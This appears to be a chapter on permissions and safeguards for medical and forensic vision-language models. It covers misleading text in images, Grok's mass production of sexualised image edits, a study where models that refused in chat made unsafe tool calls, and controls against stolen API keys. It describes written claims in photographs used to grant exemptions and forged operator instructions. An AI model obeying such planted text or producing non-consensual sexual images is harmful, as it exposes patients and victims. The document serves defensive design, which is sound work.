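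Text in an image can mislead a model even when nobody is attacking the system. Pathologists often write on glass slides, and in a survey of five German institutions, 18% of slides had pen marks. Text outside the image can also mislead a model. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) found that text dominated the models' decisions even when the image contained the evidence, and that irrelevant clinical history heavily influenced them.

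These experiments changed diagnoses rather than permissions, but a written claim in a photograph that its use is authorised would reach the model by the same route as the false radiology report. If the model uses that claim to decide whether a medical or forensic exemption applies, anyone who can write on the photograph can try to grant themselves the exemption.

The deployment context has to reach the model through a channel that neither the user nor anything in the image can alter. In the dermatology service, the hospital's software would check the referral before running the model and put the result in the operator's instructions. The patient's history would go in a separate field. The model could use it as evidence about the disease, but the access software would ignore it.

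OpenAI's Model Spec supports this separation because it gives text in images no authority by default. But a higher-ranking instruction can give such text authority, and an operator could do that by accident. For example, a hospital that tells the model to follow the instructions on a scanned referral letter gives authority to whoever wrote the letter. The model may also fail to follow the ranking of instructions, which is another reason to leave the access check to separate software.

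### Separate permissions for analysing and making pictures

In late December 2025, Elon Musk announced that users of the social network X could edit posted pictures with one click, using the chatbot Grok. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimates that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January. The estimate is based on a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok produced in that period. An AI-assisted count found that 12,995 of the sample, or 65%, were sexualised. The researchers also found 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which gives an estimate of about 23,000 among all 4.6 million.

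The sample is large enough that sampling error barely affects the 3 million figure, but it leaves a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000 for the images of children. The definition matters more, because it covers people in swimwear or underwear as well as sexual poses. The researchers didn't see the prompts or original pictures, so they couldn't tell how many images lacked the subject's consent, or how many were edits at all. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes the estimate of 23,000 images of children as a minimum number of child abuse images, which is a stronger claim than the estimate supports. Even if only a tenth of the 3 million were edits made without consent, that would be about 27,000 a day.

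A person who posts a holiday photograph expects others to look at it, and may not mind a model describing it. Editing lets any of those viewers turn it into something the person never agreed to. The editing feature became available only to paying users on 9 January, but payment is weak evidence of what someone intends to do. Further restrictions on edits that undress people followed on 14 January.

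Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, found that it is unsafe to leave the editing tool connected and rely on the model to refuse. They gave five open models harmful requests, first as plain chat and then with tools available, such as one for retrieving patient records. Of the requests a model had refused in chat, 10% to 52% led to an unsafe tool call in the ordinary tool setting. The wording also changed when the tools were added, so access to tools may not explain the whole difference. Adding explicit safety rules to the system instructions reduced the gap but did not eliminate it. For Qwen3-14B, the share was 63% under neutral instructions and 39% under the stricter ones.

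A service approved only for analysis should have no image-making tool connected to it. If a dermatology model can return only text, someone who steals access to it can't use it to make a fake nude image of a patient, even if the model fails to refuse.

A European ban on nudification tools, which took effect on 2 December 2026, gives providers a further reason to control editing. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* explains that the ban covers systems built for nudification, systems placed on the market without reasonable safety measures against it, and deployers who use systems for that purpose. Euronews (2026) describes the target as false intimate content of real people made without their consent. The ban therefore seems to allow a surgeon to preview a breast reconstruction at the patient's request, which Minnesota's law, as xAI reads it, does not.

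Some legitimate work needs new pictures. For example, a dermatology teacher may want synthetic pictures that show a rare rash on several skin tones without exposing a patient. Like synthetic training images, these pictures have to show the disease correctly. Patient Care Online's *AI-Generated Dermatologic Images Show Poor Diagnostic Accuracy, Underrepresent Skin of Color* reports a study by Lucie Joerg and colleagues, who made 4,000 images of 20 common skin conditions with four AI tools in June and July 2024. Two dermatology residents rated a random 200 of the images and judged 15% of those accurate. Only 10.2% of the 4,000 showed dark skin.

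Adobe Firefly's images came closest to the American population in skin tone, with 38.1% showing dark skin, but under 1% of its rated images were accurate. ChatGPT-4o and Stable Diffusion reached about 22% accuracy. Image generators have improved since 2024, so these figures no longer fairly measure the best tools, but they show that images with varied skin tones can still mislead people learning to recognize a disease.

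A medical school could have a separate permission for a tool that makes pictures of adults from written descriptions and accepts no uploaded photographs, which would prevent the edits that made Grok notorious. A dermatologist would approve each picture before students saw it. The files should also contain provenance metadata, a record of how they were made. Microsoft attaches such metadata to its AI images, and it helped investigators trace many of the pictures in the stolen-key case.

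### What each control can do

Limiting a service to a narrow task, such as reviewing referred skin photographs, stops people from using it as a general chatbot, as long as software enforces the limit. The limit doesn't stop misuse that looks like the permitted task, such as a clinician opening a neighbour's referral out of curiosity. It barely affects confidentiality, because no additional people see the patient's picture, but a doctor with an unusual question has to ask it elsewhere.

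The model can give structured outputs by filling in a form with fixed choices for a lesion's body site, size, colour and border and the possible diagnoses. The software discards anything else, including sexualised descriptions and patients' names. The answers are also shorter, so they reveal less if they leak. A thief could still use correct labels to sort a collection of stolen intimate photographs. Forms also lose findings that nobody anticipated, so a forensic pathologist will probably need a free-text field for wounds, and that field can be misused.

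A separate program that enforces fixed limits can block a new image, a name or a forbidden tool call even when a long conversation or a misleading caption has fooled the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* advises checking every tool call against the signed-in user's authorisation. Such a program misses what it can't recognise, such as a description that identifies a patient by their job and village. It also raises false alarms. The simple rules that Gupta and colleagues used to detect unsafe tool calls flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless runs, depending on the model. Because the program has to read confidential answers, a hospital or law firm should run it on its own computers.

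**Expiry.** A permission that ends after a shift, or when a case closes, stops former employees from using it and limits the use of forgotten keys. It doesn't stop a thief who uses the key before it expires or who can renew it. Renewing access is a nuisance during an emergency. A criminal case may also last for years, so a laboratory needs a way to renew access without explaining the evidence to the provider each time.

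Logs don't stop misuse directly, but they can reveal a slow pattern, such as one clinician repeatedly opening other doctors' referrals. They miss misuse that resembles ordinary work, and they are useless if nobody reads them. Logs can also be very sensitive. A log with every photograph and answer is a second medical record, and a log of a defence lawyer's questions about autopsy photographs may reveal the planned defence. The operator, rather than the provider, can keep the detailed log, replacing each picture with a digital fingerprint and recording the account, time, case number and type of answer. The provider needs little more than the account, the volume of requests and any that were blocked.

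**Human review.** Akbasli and colleagues call for mandatory human verification, which can catch a false diagnosis caused by text in a scan. A clinician who checks their own requests won't report their own misuse, so a second person has to review a sample of requests and approve rare actions, such as identifying someone. Reviewers can miss a purpose that emerges only over several conversations. Review also means that one more person sees an intimate photograph or a privileged legal file. The hospital or law firm should use its own staff as reviewers where it can, since they already have the same duty of confidentiality.

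Revoking a key ends access for everyone using it, but it can't recover pictures or answers they already have. Any other stolen keys also keep working, as Microsoft found. Each clinic needs its own key, because revoking a shared one interrupts every clinic that uses it. Revoking access to the model should leave patient records and legal files untouched.

### A stolen dermatology account

A thief who gets a clinician's password for the dermatology service still has to use the hospital's software, which accepts only referred photographs and returns only a form. The main harm is that the thief can see the clinician's patients. A rule about vision models can't prevent that, so the hospital needs ordinary security, such as a second sign-in step and access limited to the clinician's own referrals.

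A stolen API key is worse for the provider because the thief can bypass the hospital's software and write the protected operator instructions, including a false statement that every picture came from a referral. If the hospital's software was enforcing the narrow task and the form, those limits are lost too. Only the limits the provider has attached to the key itself remain, so those should include text-only output, an expiry time and a way to detect unusual use.

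In an invented example, a thief takes a clinic's key at 6 p.m. on a Friday, and the clinic notices at 9 a.m. on Monday. A fast thief sends 60 pictures an hour and a slow one sends 5. The table shows each control separately.

| Control on the key | Fast thief | Slow thief |
|---|---:|---:|
| None until Monday morning | 3,780 pictures | 315 pictures |
| Key expires at 8 p.m. on Friday | 120 | 10 |
| Alert at 30 pictures in an hour, then revocation within 30 minutes | 60 | 315 |
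| Each picture needs a referral signature the thief can't make | 0 | 0 |

The number of pictures a thief can process with a stolen key is *r* × min(*E*, *D* + *R*), where *r* is the thief's hourly rate, *E* is the time until the key expires, *D* is the time until someone detects the theft and *R* is the time needed to revoke the key. A usage alert works well against a fast thief, but a slow one never sets it off. Expiry limits how many pictures either thief can process, provided the thief can't renew the key.

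The referral signature is the strongest protection in the table. The hospital's referral system signs each photograph to confirm that it is linked to an open case, much as the signed credentials described earlier confirm a clinician's licence. The signing key has to be on a different computer from the API key, or one break-in could expose both.

On Monday, the clinic revokes the old key and issues a new one, and its doctors may lose the service for an hour or a morning. The provider can check its log to see how many requests the thief made and when. Under the service's specification, the provider deletes each photograph after answering, so the thief should not have found earlier patients' pictures in the account.
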